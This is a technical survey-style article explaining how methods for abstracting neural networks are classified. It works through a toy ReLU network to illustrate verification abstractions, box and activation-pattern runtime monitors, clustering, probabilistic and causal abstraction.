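# How methods for abstracting neural networks are classified: Boolean, causal, clustering, probabilistic and box abstractions

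## Neural networks, activations and smaller models of them

An abstraction of a neural network is a smaller or simpler model of the network, together with a rule that links the model to the original. Researchers in formal verification, runtime monitoring and interpretability build abstractions mostly because trained networks are very large and smaller models are easier to examine. Formal verification seeks a mathematical proof that a network never breaks a stated rule, and the main obstacle is the network's size. The problem is NP-complete even for simple networks and simple rules, so in the worst case the running time of known methods grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *A Literature Review on Verification and Abstraction of Neural Networks* (Kanav, Křetínský and Rieder, 2025), which covers ten years of papers from formal verification conferences, describes abstraction as a way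 to verify larger networks. Interpretability researchers want a model that a person can read. Designers of runtime monitors want a compact record of a network's normal behaviour that a second program can consult while the network runs.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Its neurons each hold a single number and are arranged in layers, with an input layer for the data, an output layer for the result, and hidden layers in between. In a feedforward network, the simplest kind, values move only from input to output. Each neuron after the input layer multiplies the previous layer's values by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

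A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x). It leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the kink at zero, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that a network with ReLU activations can approximate any continuous function.

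Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, explain their box monitor, a program that records the range of each neuron's values, on a toy network that makes a convenient running example. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and has a hidden layer of two neurons with no biases:

h1 = ReLU(−0.2 x1 + 0.8 x2)

h2 = ReLU(0.3 x1 + 0.6 x2)

An output score, which is an addition to their network for the sake of illustration, turns the two values into a decision:

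s = h1 + h2 − 0.6

The network answers class A when s is above 0 and class B otherwise. On the input (0.5, 0.5), the first neuron computes −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3 and the second 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.45, so the score is 0.15 and the answer is A. On (0.7, 0.1), the first neuron's weighted sum is −0.14 + 0.08 = −0.06, which ReLU turns into 0. Henzinger and colleagues give nine labelled inputs, and the network with the added score classifies all nine correctly.

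| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | s | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.29 | A |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.28 | A |
| (0.2, 0.7) | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.40 | A |
| (0.7, 0.2) | 0.02 | 0.33 | −0.25 | B |
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.30 | −0.26 | B |
| (0.7, 0.1) | 0 | 0.27 | −0.33 | B |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 | B |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0 | 0.39 | −0.21 | B |

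The pair (h1, h2) in each row is an activation vector, the list of values that the neurons of one layer produce for one input. Real layers have more neurons. The two networks on which Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor had 40 and 84 in the last hidden layer, which is small by current standards. Some methods simplify the vector before using it, for example by recording only whether each neuron is on (above zero) or off. The simplified vector is called an activation pattern.

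The column under h1 in the table lists a single neuron's value for every input in the data set. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, call such a list the neuron's semantics. They acknowledge that it is only a finite sample of what the neuron computes, since the neuron has a value for every possible input and the list covers only those in the data set.

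The network also gives an output for every pair of numbers, including pairs very different from the nine. The input (3, 0.1) has a large x1 and a small x2, like the class B inputs, but its values are far more extreme. The network computes h1 = 0, h2 = 0.96 and s = 0.36, so it assigns the input to class A. The output doesn't indicate that the input is unusual. Researchers call an input unlike those used in training an out-of-distribution input.

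### Two products under one name

The word "abstraction" covers two different products. One is a smaller network, or a model of some other form, that takes an input and returns an answer, so people can run it in place of the original. The other is a stored summary of the activations that the network produced on some data. A program can use this summary only to check whether a new activation vector fits it, not to classify an input.

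An abstraction that can itself be run differs from other small networks in its link to the original. Engineers have long shrunk networks by pruning, which deletes weights or neurons, and by knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". Both can produce a good small network, but Chau and colleagues object that neither gives it a formal relation to the original, so verifying the small network is "of no use to verifying the original one". On their account, an abstraction also maps its parts to parts of the original, which might allow a proof or counterexample to be transferred to the original.

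One can sometimes answer this objection by supplying the missing link between the small network and the large one. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) treats several pruning techniques as replacing one mechanism with a simpler one, such as replacing a neuron with its average value and folding that constant into the biases of the next layer. This framing can indicate when a pruned network qualifies as an approximate abstraction. Whether a small network qualifies therefore depends on whether someone can state and defend how it relates to the large one, rather than on the procedure that made it.

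Stored summaries are linked to the data. Henzinger and colleagues start from a finite set X of activation vectors and define an abstraction as a set Y that contains all of X and infinitely many other vectors. They want Y to be simple enough that a program can build it with little computation and test membership quickly. Because Y contains all of X, a monitor that uses Y never rejects an input used to build it. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, regard this full enclosure of the data as the distinguishing feature of monitors from the formal methods community. A statistical monitor might instead assume that each neuron's values follow a bell curve and reject the tails, including some training inputs. Y requires no assumption about the distribution, but it must stretch to include every outlier in the data.

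### When a proof carries over

An over-approximation is a model or set that includes everything the original can do, and possibly more. Albarghouthi's textbook gives the small example of a network that adds x and −x, whose output is therefore always 0. If we know only that x lies between 0 and 1, and compute with ranges instead of single values, the first term lies in [0, 1], the second in [−1, 0], and their sum in [−1, 1]. That range includes the true output, 0, but also many values the network never produces, because the calculation keeps the range of each term and does not record that one is the negative of the other.

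The range [−1, 1] is wider than the network's actual range of outputs, but it is enough to prove, without running the network, that the output never exceeds 1 for any x between 0 and 1. An abstraction is sound when whatever one proves about it also holds for the original. This guarantee covers only statements that something never happens. For example, the range contains 1, but one can't conclude that the network ever outputs 1, and in fact it never does.

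Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, write the requirement as an implication. For a set P of permitted inputs and a set Q of bad outputs, if the abstract network maps no input in P to an output in Q, then neither does the original. They add that this implication also needs a proof, because verification software has bugs. They propose that a complete argument should contain two proofs that an independent program can check, one about the abstract network and one showing that it over-approximates the original.

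An abstract network that overestimates the original's output can raise false alarms. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019), the abstract network's output is at least as large as the original's on every input, so an upper limit that holds for the abstract network also holds for the original. When the abstract network exceeds the limit, the verifier returns an input where this happens. That input may be a spurious counterexample, meaning that the original stays within the limit there. In that case, the verifier refines the abstract network by restoring some of the lost detail and tries again. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) gives a numerical example of this approach. On the input (3, 1), the original network outputs −6, its abstraction outputs 6, and a refined, slightly larger abstraction outputs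 1. If the rule to prove is that the output never exceeds 5, the first abstraction raises a false alarm at (3, 1) and the refined one does not. If the limit were 0, the refined abstraction would still raise a false alarm there, and the verifier would need another round of refinement and a larger network.

Henzinger and colleagues also say that their stored summaries over-approximate, but they mean that the summaries contain the vectors seen in training. This is a much weaker property than containing every vector the network can produce. A summary of the nine vectors in the table need not contain (0, 0.96), the vector that the toy network produces on (3, 0.1). A monitor needs such gaps, because a summary that contained every possible vector would never give a warning.

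### Fidelity, and what it leaves open

Many small models come with no proof, and their builders instead report fidelity, which is how often the model and the network give the same answer on a set of inputs. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, measured the fidelity of decision trees they extracted from networks by querying them. On a heart-disease data set, the tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases. It gave the correct diagnosis on 81.8%, against 84.5% for the network. Fidelity is therefore different from accuracy, and on a DNA-sequence task the tree was right more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%). Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found cases where a simple model with high fidelity to a network predicted the data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

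High fidelity can also be hard to achieve. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distilled networks into students of identical design, which could in principle have copied their teachers exactly. A small student network for handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. A larger one, for photographs in a hundred classes, agreed far less often. They attribute much of the shortfall to optimisation, because the student failed to match its teacher even on the images used for distillation. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports agreement below 100% in every case.

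Agreement alone does not establish a connection between two networks. Stanton and colleagues imagine two independently trained networks that are right 75% and 95% of the time. These must agree on at least 70% of inputs, because both are right on at least that many. As a control, the researchers propose distilling a second student from an unrelated teacher and checking whether it agrees with the first teacher as well as the first student does.

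A perfect fidelity score does not guarantee that a simpler model fully captures the toy network's behavior. The rule "class A when x2 is above 0.4, otherwise class B" matches the network on all nine inputs, a fidelity of 100%, and is much easier to read. But on (3, 0.1), the rule gives B and the network gives A. The rule also has no counterpart to h1 or h2, so it cannot predict what the network would do if h1 were held at zero while the rest of the computation ran.

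That last kind of change, an intervention, is the test that matters in causal abstraction. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a high-level description of a network is causally correct if interventions on the description have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. Checking only that the two give the same answers does not test this, and some evidence suggests that matching answers are a poor guide to matching responses to change. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions, first by how strongly each model favoured one answer and then by how much that preference shifted when the researchers deleted a sentence from the prompt. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the median pair of models scored 0.72 on the first comparison and 0.45 on the second. These models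 were independent systems, not abstractions of one another. Part of the gap also came from pairs of models agreeing on which answer was right, and it narrowed, and sometimes reversed, once the researchers took the correct answer into account.

A small model could preserve a limit on the output that holds for every input, the network's usual answer on familiar inputs, the region where familiar activations lie, or the effect of changes made inside the network. The rule about x2 preserves only one of these. A model that preserved all four exactly would probably not be much smaller than the network, and the methods differ in which of them they preserve.

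## How the methods are classified

Surveys rarely classify these methods by what each method preserves. A survey for engineers who verify networks uses different criteria from one for engineers who monitor them, and the methods' names come from other papers. Methods may therefore share a name but have little in common, or be nearly the same under different names.

### What the surveys sort by

Verification methods can be divided most directly by which part of the network they simplify. *A review of abstraction methods towards verifying neural networks*, by Boudardara, Boussif and colleagues, separates methods that abstract activation functions from methods that reduce the size of the model, and concentrates on the second group. Abstracting an activation function keeps every neuron but replaces a function such as ReLU with something easier to reason about, often straight lines. If both inputs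 of the toy network lie between 0 and 1, the weighted sum z of its first neuron lies between −0.2 and 0.8. Over that range, ReLU(z) never falls below 0 and never rises above the line 0.8(z + 0.2). A verifier can use these two limits instead of ReLU itself, but it loses some precision. On the input (0.5, 0.5), for example, both z and the neuron's value are 0.3, but the limits allow anything from 0 to 0.4. Size reduction keeps the activation function and deletes or merges neurons.

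Chau and colleagues further divide size-reduction methods by how they determine whether two neurons are similar enough to merge. Syntactic methods compare the neurons' weights. One such method treats two neurons as equivalent, or bisimilar, when they have the same incoming weights, bias and activation function. A looser version lets each weight and the bias differ by up to a tolerance δ. Semantic methods instead compare the neurons' values on a set of inputs. In the toy network, the incoming weights are −0.2 and 0.8 for h1 and 0.3 and 0.6 for h2, so the two count as similar only if δ is at least 0.5. Their values differ by at most 0.15 on the four class A inputs but by as much as 0.39 on the class B inputs. A semantic method given only the class A inputs might merge them, while one given all nine inputs would be less likely to. According to Chau and colleagues, syntactic methods allow over-approximation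 guarantees for all inputs. Semantic methods follow the original network much more closely on typical inputs, but their error is harder to analyse.

Albarghouthi classifies verification methods differently, as constraint-based or abstraction-based. Constraint-based methods turn the network and the rule into a system of constraints and solve it, whereas abstraction-based methods run the network on an infinite set of inputs at once. The result is a set of possible outputs rather than a smaller network. Chau and colleagues separate such methods from their own because the abstraction exists only inside the verification algorithm, and nobody can reuse or inspect it afterwards.

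Broader reviews may not give abstraction its own category. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) sort 46 studies into eight categories, mostly by mathematical technique. They group over-approximation with reachability analysis, which works out the states a system could reach. They group abstraction and refinement with SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together. Kanav and colleagues cover only formal verification conferences, so they leave out work published only at machine learning conferences.

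Cheng and colleagues contrast monitors from two research communities, machine learning and formal methods. Machine learning monitors typically score how unusual an input looks, for instance by the network's confidence in its answer or by how far an activation vector lies from the average. Formal methods monitors enclose all the recorded data in one or more regions. One box around all nine activation vectors of the toy network would contain (0.2, 0.4), which lies in the empty space between the two classes, while a separate box for each class would exclude it. The contrast isn't strict. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a box closely resembles a statistical test on each neuron's range, and they describe a leading detector from the machine learning community that uses on-off patterns, an idea from formal methods.

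Designers of a complete system also need to know where a monitor goes. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) distinguish internal monitors, which engineers train as part of the network, from external ones, which a separate safety team can add later. They divide external monitors mainly by whether they observe the network's inputs, hidden layers or outputs. Monitors that store activations fall under hidden layers, where the survey has further headings for continuous values, binary activations and agreement between layers. These headings fit imperfectly, because the survey lists "abstraction boxes" as a way to store binary activations, but the boxes of Henzinger and colleagues hold ranges of continuous values.

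Other schemes group monitors differently. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on 3D object detection, cites a taxonomy with four groups, based on confidence, performance, inconsistency and past experience. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) attributes the variety of approaches to research communities working separately, and warns that each approach covers only some of the safety risks.

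### The building algorithm and the stored structure

The labels Boolean, box, clustering, probabilistic and causal come from separate papers, and no published survey appears to use all five together. Researchers don't always agree on the names. For example, Henzinger and colleagues use "Boolean abstraction" for a monitor that Cheng built with Nührenberg and Yasuoka, but the later tutorial by Cheng and colleagues calls the same idea monitoring with binary neuron activation patterns.

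The labels also describe different things. "Clustering" refers to an algorithm that builds an abstraction and "box" to a structure that stores one, so it helps to classify methods by algorithm and structure separately.

The algorithm determines what to discard. It may compare each value with a threshold, keep only a minimum and a maximum, group similar vectors, count how often each pattern occurs, or search for parts of the network that behave like the variables of a simpler program. The structure determines what a program can look up later and how quickly. The toy network illustrates most of the structures in use:

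- A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph that stores a set of on-off patterns as a series of yes-or-no tests. Of the nine inputs, six turn both neurons on and three turn on only h2. Since h2 is on in both patterns and h1 can be either, the diagram needs a single test, whether h2 is on.
- An array of binary words lists the same patterns in full, as 11 and 01.
- A box keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, here 0 to 0.52 for h1 and 0.27 to 0.51 for h2.
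- Cluster centres are the averages of groups of similar vectors. Grouping the vectors by class gives (0.40, 0.48) for A and about (0.01, 0.32) for B.
- A probability table records how often each pattern occurs, which is 6/9 for 11 and 3/9 for 01.
- A Markov chain stores a set of states and the probability of moving from each state to each other state. It suits networks that read their input step by step, which the toy network doesn't.
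- A causal graph consists of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. A detailed graph of the toy network would have arrows from the two inputs to h1 and h2, and from these to the class. A smaller one might replace h1 and h2 with a single variable.

Some of these structures differ only in the time and memory they need. The BDD and the array hold the same two patterns, so monitors that used them would accept the same inputs. Cheng and colleagues explain that checking a pattern against a BDD takes time proportional to the number of monitored neurons. But the diagram's size depends on the order of the tests, and finding the best order is NP-complete. Henzinger and colleagues consider the approach workable only for layers with a few neurons. An array is less compact, but a graphics processor can compare a new pattern with all the array's rows in parallel.

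*Prophecy* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in a tool that learns rules about a network's behaviour from its activations. The tool originally stored its rules in a dictionary, and searching all of them took a lot of computation for a monitor that had to run alongside the network. With a newer option, the tool queries a decision tree directly.

Other changes of structure affect whether a monitor accepts an input. The unusual input (3, 0.1) produces the familiar on-off pattern 01, so a monitor with one set of patterns for both classes would accept it. But a box monitor would give a warning, because h2 is 0.96, far outside the box.

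The storage axis has no natural place for an abstract network, which needs no stored activation patterns once someone has built it.

### Methods with more than one label

The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues is also a clustering method. It can divide the activation vectors of each class into groups with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres so that each vector lies close to one of them. It then draws one box around each group. The clustering is optional, but Henzinger and colleagues found that it can improve precision substantially.

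Probabilistic methods often need clusters too. A finite-state Markov chain can't have a separate state for every possible activation vector, so a method that builds one from continuous activations must first group them. *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026) uses k-means and other clustering methods to approximate a probability distribution, and treats a regular grid as a special kind of clustering.

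Several methods are causal and also belong to another class. *Neuron Dependency Graphs* introduces a graph in which each node is the on-off value of a neuron and each arrow is an approximate logical implication. In the toy network, "if h1 is on, then h2 is on" holds for all nine inputs but fails on a tenth, (−1, 0), where h1 is 0.2 and h2 is 0. The graph is Boolean because it records whether each neuron is on or off, and causal in its intended use because the paper tests whether the graph responds to interventions as the network does.

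"Boolean" can also describe the task a network performs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies how GPT-2 small evaluates logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". One candidate causal model has an intermediate variable for the value of the whole bracket, and another has a variable for only part of it. These variables are true or false, but the neurons that carry them need not be simply on or off.

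Causal methods also group neurons or variables. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) partitions the neurons into cells, one for each variable of the simpler model, plus one for neurons that correspond to no variable. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an algorithm that takes a detailed causal model and chosen clusters and returns a smaller causal model. In its worked example, variables A and B become a single variable, X.

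*Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021) combines the probabilistic and causal labels. It builds a Bayesian network, a graph with a table of probabilities at each node, to represent the distribution of features in the hidden layers and what the paper calls their causal relationships. However, the features come from activations on training inputs, which are weaker evidence of causation than the interventions that causal abstraction requires.

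Boxes can help shrink a network. In their 2025 work on proof production, Elboher and colleagues compute the range of values each neuron could take on the permitted inputs and merge neurons with similar ranges. In one example, they merge three hidden neurons into one.

### Words with two meanings

In constraint solving, a Boolean abstraction simplifies a formula instead of a network. Suppose a verifier must check whether h1 can be 0 in the toy network while h1 or h2 exceeds 0.6, which is enough to guarantee class A. The formula is "h1 = 0, and either h1 > 0.6 or h2 > 0.6". The solver replaces the three comparisons with letters that can be true or false, giving "p, and either q or r", and looks for values that make this true. It may first try p and q, which fails because h1 can't be both 0 and above 0.6. It then excludes that pair and tries p and r, which the input (3, 0.1) satisfies. Albarghouthi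 devotes a chapter of his textbook to DPLL modulo theories, an algorithm that works this way.

This kind of Boolean abstraction is sound because if no combination of letters works, no numbers do either. A monitor's set of on-off patterns lacks this property, because the nine-input record omits the pattern 10, which the toy network produces on (−1, 0).

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) uses on-off patterns in a third way, between these two. It applies them to robustness verification, which aims to prove that small changes to an input don't alter the network's answer. Each pattern covers all the network's neurons, not just one layer, and helps specify the inputs for which the proof should hold.

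"Box" can mean a range around observed values or a range that a verifier calculates. For the class B inputs in the toy data, Henzinger and colleagues observe a box of [0, 0.04] for h1 and [0.27, 0.39] for h2. A verifier would instead start from the ranges of the five class B inputs, which are [0.6, 0.9] for x1 and [0.1, 0.2] for x2. Propagating these ranges through the weights and ReLU gives [0, 0.04] for h1 and [0.24, 0.39] for h2.

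The two boxes look almost alike but support different conclusions. The propagated box covers every input in the rectangle, including those nobody tested. Since h1 + h2 can't exceed 0.43, the score can't exceed −0.17, and the network must assign the whole rectangle to class B. The observed box is guaranteed to cover only the recorded vectors. It leaves out the input (0.6, 0.1), which lies in the rectangle and gives an h2 of 0.24. A monitor with no added margin would therefore give a warning on an input that the verifier has proved to be class B.

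A method can cluster either the rows or the columns of a table of activations, where each row is the activation vector for one input and each column holds one neuron's values. Henzinger and colleagues cluster the rows to group similar inputs, which produces a monitor and leaves the network unchanged. *DeepAbstract* (2020) uses the same algorithm, k-means, to cluster the columns. This groups similar neurons, and replacing each group with one of its members produces a smaller network.

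"Probabilistic abstraction" has at least one other meaning. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses it for a map from each state of a whole system to a probability distribution over the network's outputs. For a vehicle that has drifted to the left of its lane, the map might give a 95% chance that the network outputs "left" and a 5% chance that it outputs "centre". An analyst can then estimate, without modelling the camera or the neurons, how likely the vehicle is to reach an unsafe state. A Bayesian network over hidden features, by contrast, describes what happens inside the neural network.

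The term "causal abstraction" covers several definitions, as *Parasite Features* (2026) points out. Each uses an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the variables of a high-level model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives a basic definition with two conditions. Every state of the high-level model must correspond to some state of the network, and the interventions allowed on the model must match those on the network and have the same effects. A strong abstraction must also allow any intervention on the high-level model. Other definitions let the network encode a variable less directly than in the values of particular neurons. Whether an algorithm counts as an abstraction of a network therefore depends on which definition the researchers chose.

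### The categories compared

Abstractions built by similar algorithms and stored as the same kind of structure can have different guarantees. *DeepAbstract* and the over-approximating method of Elboher and colleagues both merge neurons to produce a smaller network. *DeepAbstract* keeps the smaller network's accuracy above a chosen limit and bounds its output error, but the bound applies only to a chosen set of inputs and perturbed versions of them. The guarantee of Elboher and colleagues' method covers every permitted input. The table therefore lists the two kinds of merging in separate rows.

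| Category | What it simplifies | What it stores | What it guarantees | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | Each neuron's value, to on or off | A set of on-off patterns, as a BDD or an array | The set includes every pattern recorded from the data | Has the network shown this pattern before? |
| Box (observed) | Each neuron's recorded values, to a range | Lower and upper bounds, in one box or several | The boxes contain every recorded vector | Are these values within the familiar ranges? |
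| Clustering of neurons | Groups of neurons that behave alike on data | A smaller network | At most a bound on the error for the chosen inputs and nearby ones | What would the network probably answer? |
| Merging for every input | Groups of neurons, with their combined effect overestimated | A smaller network that over-approximates the original | A rule proved for the smaller network also holds for the original | Can the network ever break this rule? |
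| Probabilistic | Activations, to a limited number of features or states | Probability tables or a Markov chain | Usually nothing about a single input; the probabilities are estimates from data | How likely is this combination or sequence? |
| Causal | Parts of the network, to the variables of an algorithm | A causal graph and an alignment map | If the abstraction is exact, the same effects under every allowed intervention | What happens if this part of the computation changes? |

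## Boolean abstraction: recording which neurons are on

Boolean abstraction reduces each neuron's value to a single bit, 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and discards how strongly the neuron responds. Researchers who favour it argue that the bits reflect how a ReLU network reaches its decision. ReLU either keeps a neuron's weighted sum or replaces it with zero, so fixing the state of every neuron reduces the whole network to an affine function, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

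### One formula for each pattern

The toy network has two hidden neurons, so there are four possible patterns, each with its own formula for the score s. The first digit of a pattern is the state of h1 and the second is the state of h2.

| Pattern | Inputs that produce it | Score s |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | x2 > 0.25 x1 and x2 > −0.5 x1 | 0.1 x1 + 1.4 x2 − 0.6 |
| 01 | x2 ≤ 0.25 x1 and x2 > −0.5 x1 | 0.3 x1 + 0.6 x2 − 0.6 |
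| 10 | x2 > 0.25 x1 and x2 ≤ −0.5 x1 | −0.2 x1 + 0.8 x2 − 0.6 |
| 00 | x2 ≤ 0.25 x1 and x2 ≤ −0.5 x1 | −0.6 |

For the input (0.5, 0.5), both neurons are on, and the first formula gives 0.05 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.15, the same score as the layer-by-layer calculation.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give the construction for a network of any depth. They replace the ReLU step in each layer with a diagonal matrix that has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Multiplying these matrices with the weight matrices, and carrying the biases along, gives the affine function. They count a list of bits as an activation pattern only if some input produces it. In their example, a network with two inputs and six hidden neurons, only seven of the 64 possible lists occur, and those seven share three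 formulas: 0, −x and −y.

An unfamiliar pattern can therefore produce a familiar calculation, though this is probably uncommon. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that for all but exceptional weights, most patterns have their own formula.

A larger gap in the argument from affine functions is that it requires the state of every neuron, while a monitor usually records one layer. If the bits of the last hidden layer stay the same, neurons in earlier layers can still switch on and off and change the formula. (The toy network avoids this problem because it has only one hidden layer.) Designers of monitors give a separate reason for recording a late layer: its neurons tend to respond to high-level features of an image, so a bit records whether a feature is present. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution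 detection* (2026) relies on the affine argument and calls the pattern of active units a unique "signature" for an input or a class of inputs.

### How the 2018 monitor works

To turn an activation vector into bits, a program compares each value x with a threshold α:

b(x) = 1 if x > α, and 0 otherwise

A layer's bits, written in order, form a binary word. With ReLU the natural threshold is 0, so the word is the layer's on-off pattern. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor from such words in four steps.

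1. After training, they run the training images through the network again. For each class, they keep the images that belong to it and that the network classifies correctly, and record the word each one produces in a layer close to the output.
2. They store each class's words in a binary decision diagram.
3. They enlarge each set with similar words. The measure of similarity is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two words differ. A designer chooses a distance γ, and the program adds every word within γ of a recorded one.
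4. When the network classifies a new image, the monitor looks up the image's word in the set for the class that the network chose. If the word is missing, the monitor gives a warning.

The third step is simple in a binary decision diagram. To enlarge a set by distance 1, the program takes each neuron in turn, removes the condition on that neuron, and merges the results. For the single word 001, this gives "any value, then 01", "0, any value, 1" and "00, then any value", which together cover 001 and the three words at distance 1. Each repetition extends the distance by 1. The enlarged set can contain far more words, but the worst-case lookup time stays the same.

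On the toy network with threshold 0, all four class A inputs produce the pattern 11. Two of the five class B inputs also produce 11, and the other three produce 01. The monitor therefore stores {11} for class A and {11, 01} for class B. Because 11 is in both sets, the monitor accepts any input that produces it, whether the network classifies that input as A or B.

A separate set for each class catches the unusual input (3, 0.1), which a single set for both classes would miss. The network assigns this input to class A, but its word is 01, which no class A input produced, so the monitor gives a warning.

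Enlarging the sets by distance 1 removes that warning. The set for class A grows from {11} to {11, 01, 10}, and the set for class B grows to all four words. Class A still lacks 00, but when both neurons are off the score is −0.6 and the network always outputs B, so no input can now cause a warning. The toy network exaggerates the effect because changing one of its two bits changes half the word. In a layer of 40 neurons, distance 1 adds at most 40 neighbours for each recorded word, and distance 2 adds at most another 780.

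### How many warnings were real errors

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on two image classifiers. One recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, and they monitored all 40 neurons in its last hidden layer. The other recognises 43 kinds of German traffic sign from the GTSRB data set. They monitored a quarter of the 84 neurons in its last hidden layer and built the monitor only for the stop sign. On validation images held out from training, the digit network misclassified 1.19% and the sign network 3.27%.

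| Network | Distance γ | Images that caused a warning | Warnings that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

These first results support the basic idea. Even without enlargement, an image that caused a warning in the digit network was about nine times as likely to be misclassified as an average image. The words of familiar digits also fill very little of the space. Forty neurons allow about 1.1 trillion words, and the sets built from MNIST's 60,000 training images contain at most about 49 million of them when enlarged by distance 2, less than 0.005% of the total. Yet 99.4% of the validation images produced a word in the set for their predicted class.

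Enlarging the sets makes each warning more informative, as the last column shows, but the monitor then misses most of the errors. The table doesn't count the missed errors directly. Its percentages correspond to 119 errors on MNIST's usual test set of 10,000 images, and the monitor would catch 82 of them at distance 0, 44 at distance 1 and only 19 at distance 2.

The stop-sign results look better, but they seem to rest on few images. All the percentages match a sample of 240 images. In that sample, the monitor would have given 79, 36, 17 and 11 warnings as the distance grew, and 8, 7, 7 and 6 of them would have been for real errors. The figure of 54.54% would then mean six errors in eleven warnings.

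Cheng and colleagues recommend increasing γ on validation data until a warning is likely to indicate an error. They also argue that their monitor should be easier to certify for safety than a statistical one, because every warning is genuine in the sense that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced a word within the chosen distance. This guarantee covers only the training data, however, and in most rows of the table, most warnings were about correct answers. The test also used only ordinary digits and signs, so it measured how well the monitor finds errors on familiar kinds of image, not how well it recognises unfamiliar ones.

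### Fewer false alarms, finer words

False alarms became a practical problem when Cheng moved from standard data sets to a laboratory race track. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020), he reports that small changes, such as changing daylight, could trigger warnings when nothing unusual had happened. He considers a false-alarm rate of 1% too high for autonomous driving.

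His remedy is to enlarge the record to allow for small changes in the input. For each training input, the program calculates a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value when the input shifts by up to a chosen amount Δ. If the whole range lies above the threshold, the bit is 1, and if none of it does, the bit is 0. If the range crosses the threshold, the program accepts either value. The monitor then provably never gives a warning on an input within Δ of a training input. If the sets are kept by class, this guarantee also requires the network to assign both inputs to the same class.

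Suppose each input number in the toy network can shift by up to 0.05. For the class B input (0.9, 0.2), the weighted sum of h1 is −0.02 and can lie anywhere from −0.07 to 0.03, so its bit can be 0 or 1. The second neuron stays on. The input therefore contributes 01 and 11, both of which are already in class B's set. No such shift switches a neuron for any class A input, so class A's set remains {11} and the monitor still gives a warning on (3, 0.1). Enlarging by Hamming distance had added 01 to class A's set, although no small change to a class A input could produce it.

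On the race track, the best ordinary monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.62%. The new construction reduced this to 0.125% and detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often. Cheng calls the evaluation preliminary, and some of his monitors avoided false alarms only because they rarely gave any warning. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues treat ten images a second as a realistic speed for a driving system. At that speed, even a rate of 0.125% means one false alarm every 80 seconds on average.

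Another way to adjust the monitor is to move the threshold. Cheng mentions the average of a neuron's recorded values as an alternative to 0. Over the nine toy inputs, the averages are about 0.18 for h1 and 0.39 for h2. With these thresholds, all the class A inputs produce 11 and all the class B inputs produce 00, so the words now separate the classes. (The input (0.9, 0.2) gives h2 exactly 0.39, which counts as off.) But a bit no longer shows whether ReLU passed on or blocked the weighted sum, so a word no longer determines a single affine function, which was the original argument for using bits.

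With two bits per neuron, we can keep the threshold at 0 and add two more. The three thresholds divide a neuron's values into four intervals, which Cheng labels 00, 01, 10 and 11 from lowest to highest. Suppose the thresholds are 0, 0.2 and 0.6 for h1 and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 for h2. Every class A input then produces 10 10, while the class B inputs produce 01 01 or 00 01. The input (3, 0.1) produces 00 11, which is new for both classes because the second pair of bits now records that h2 is unusually large.

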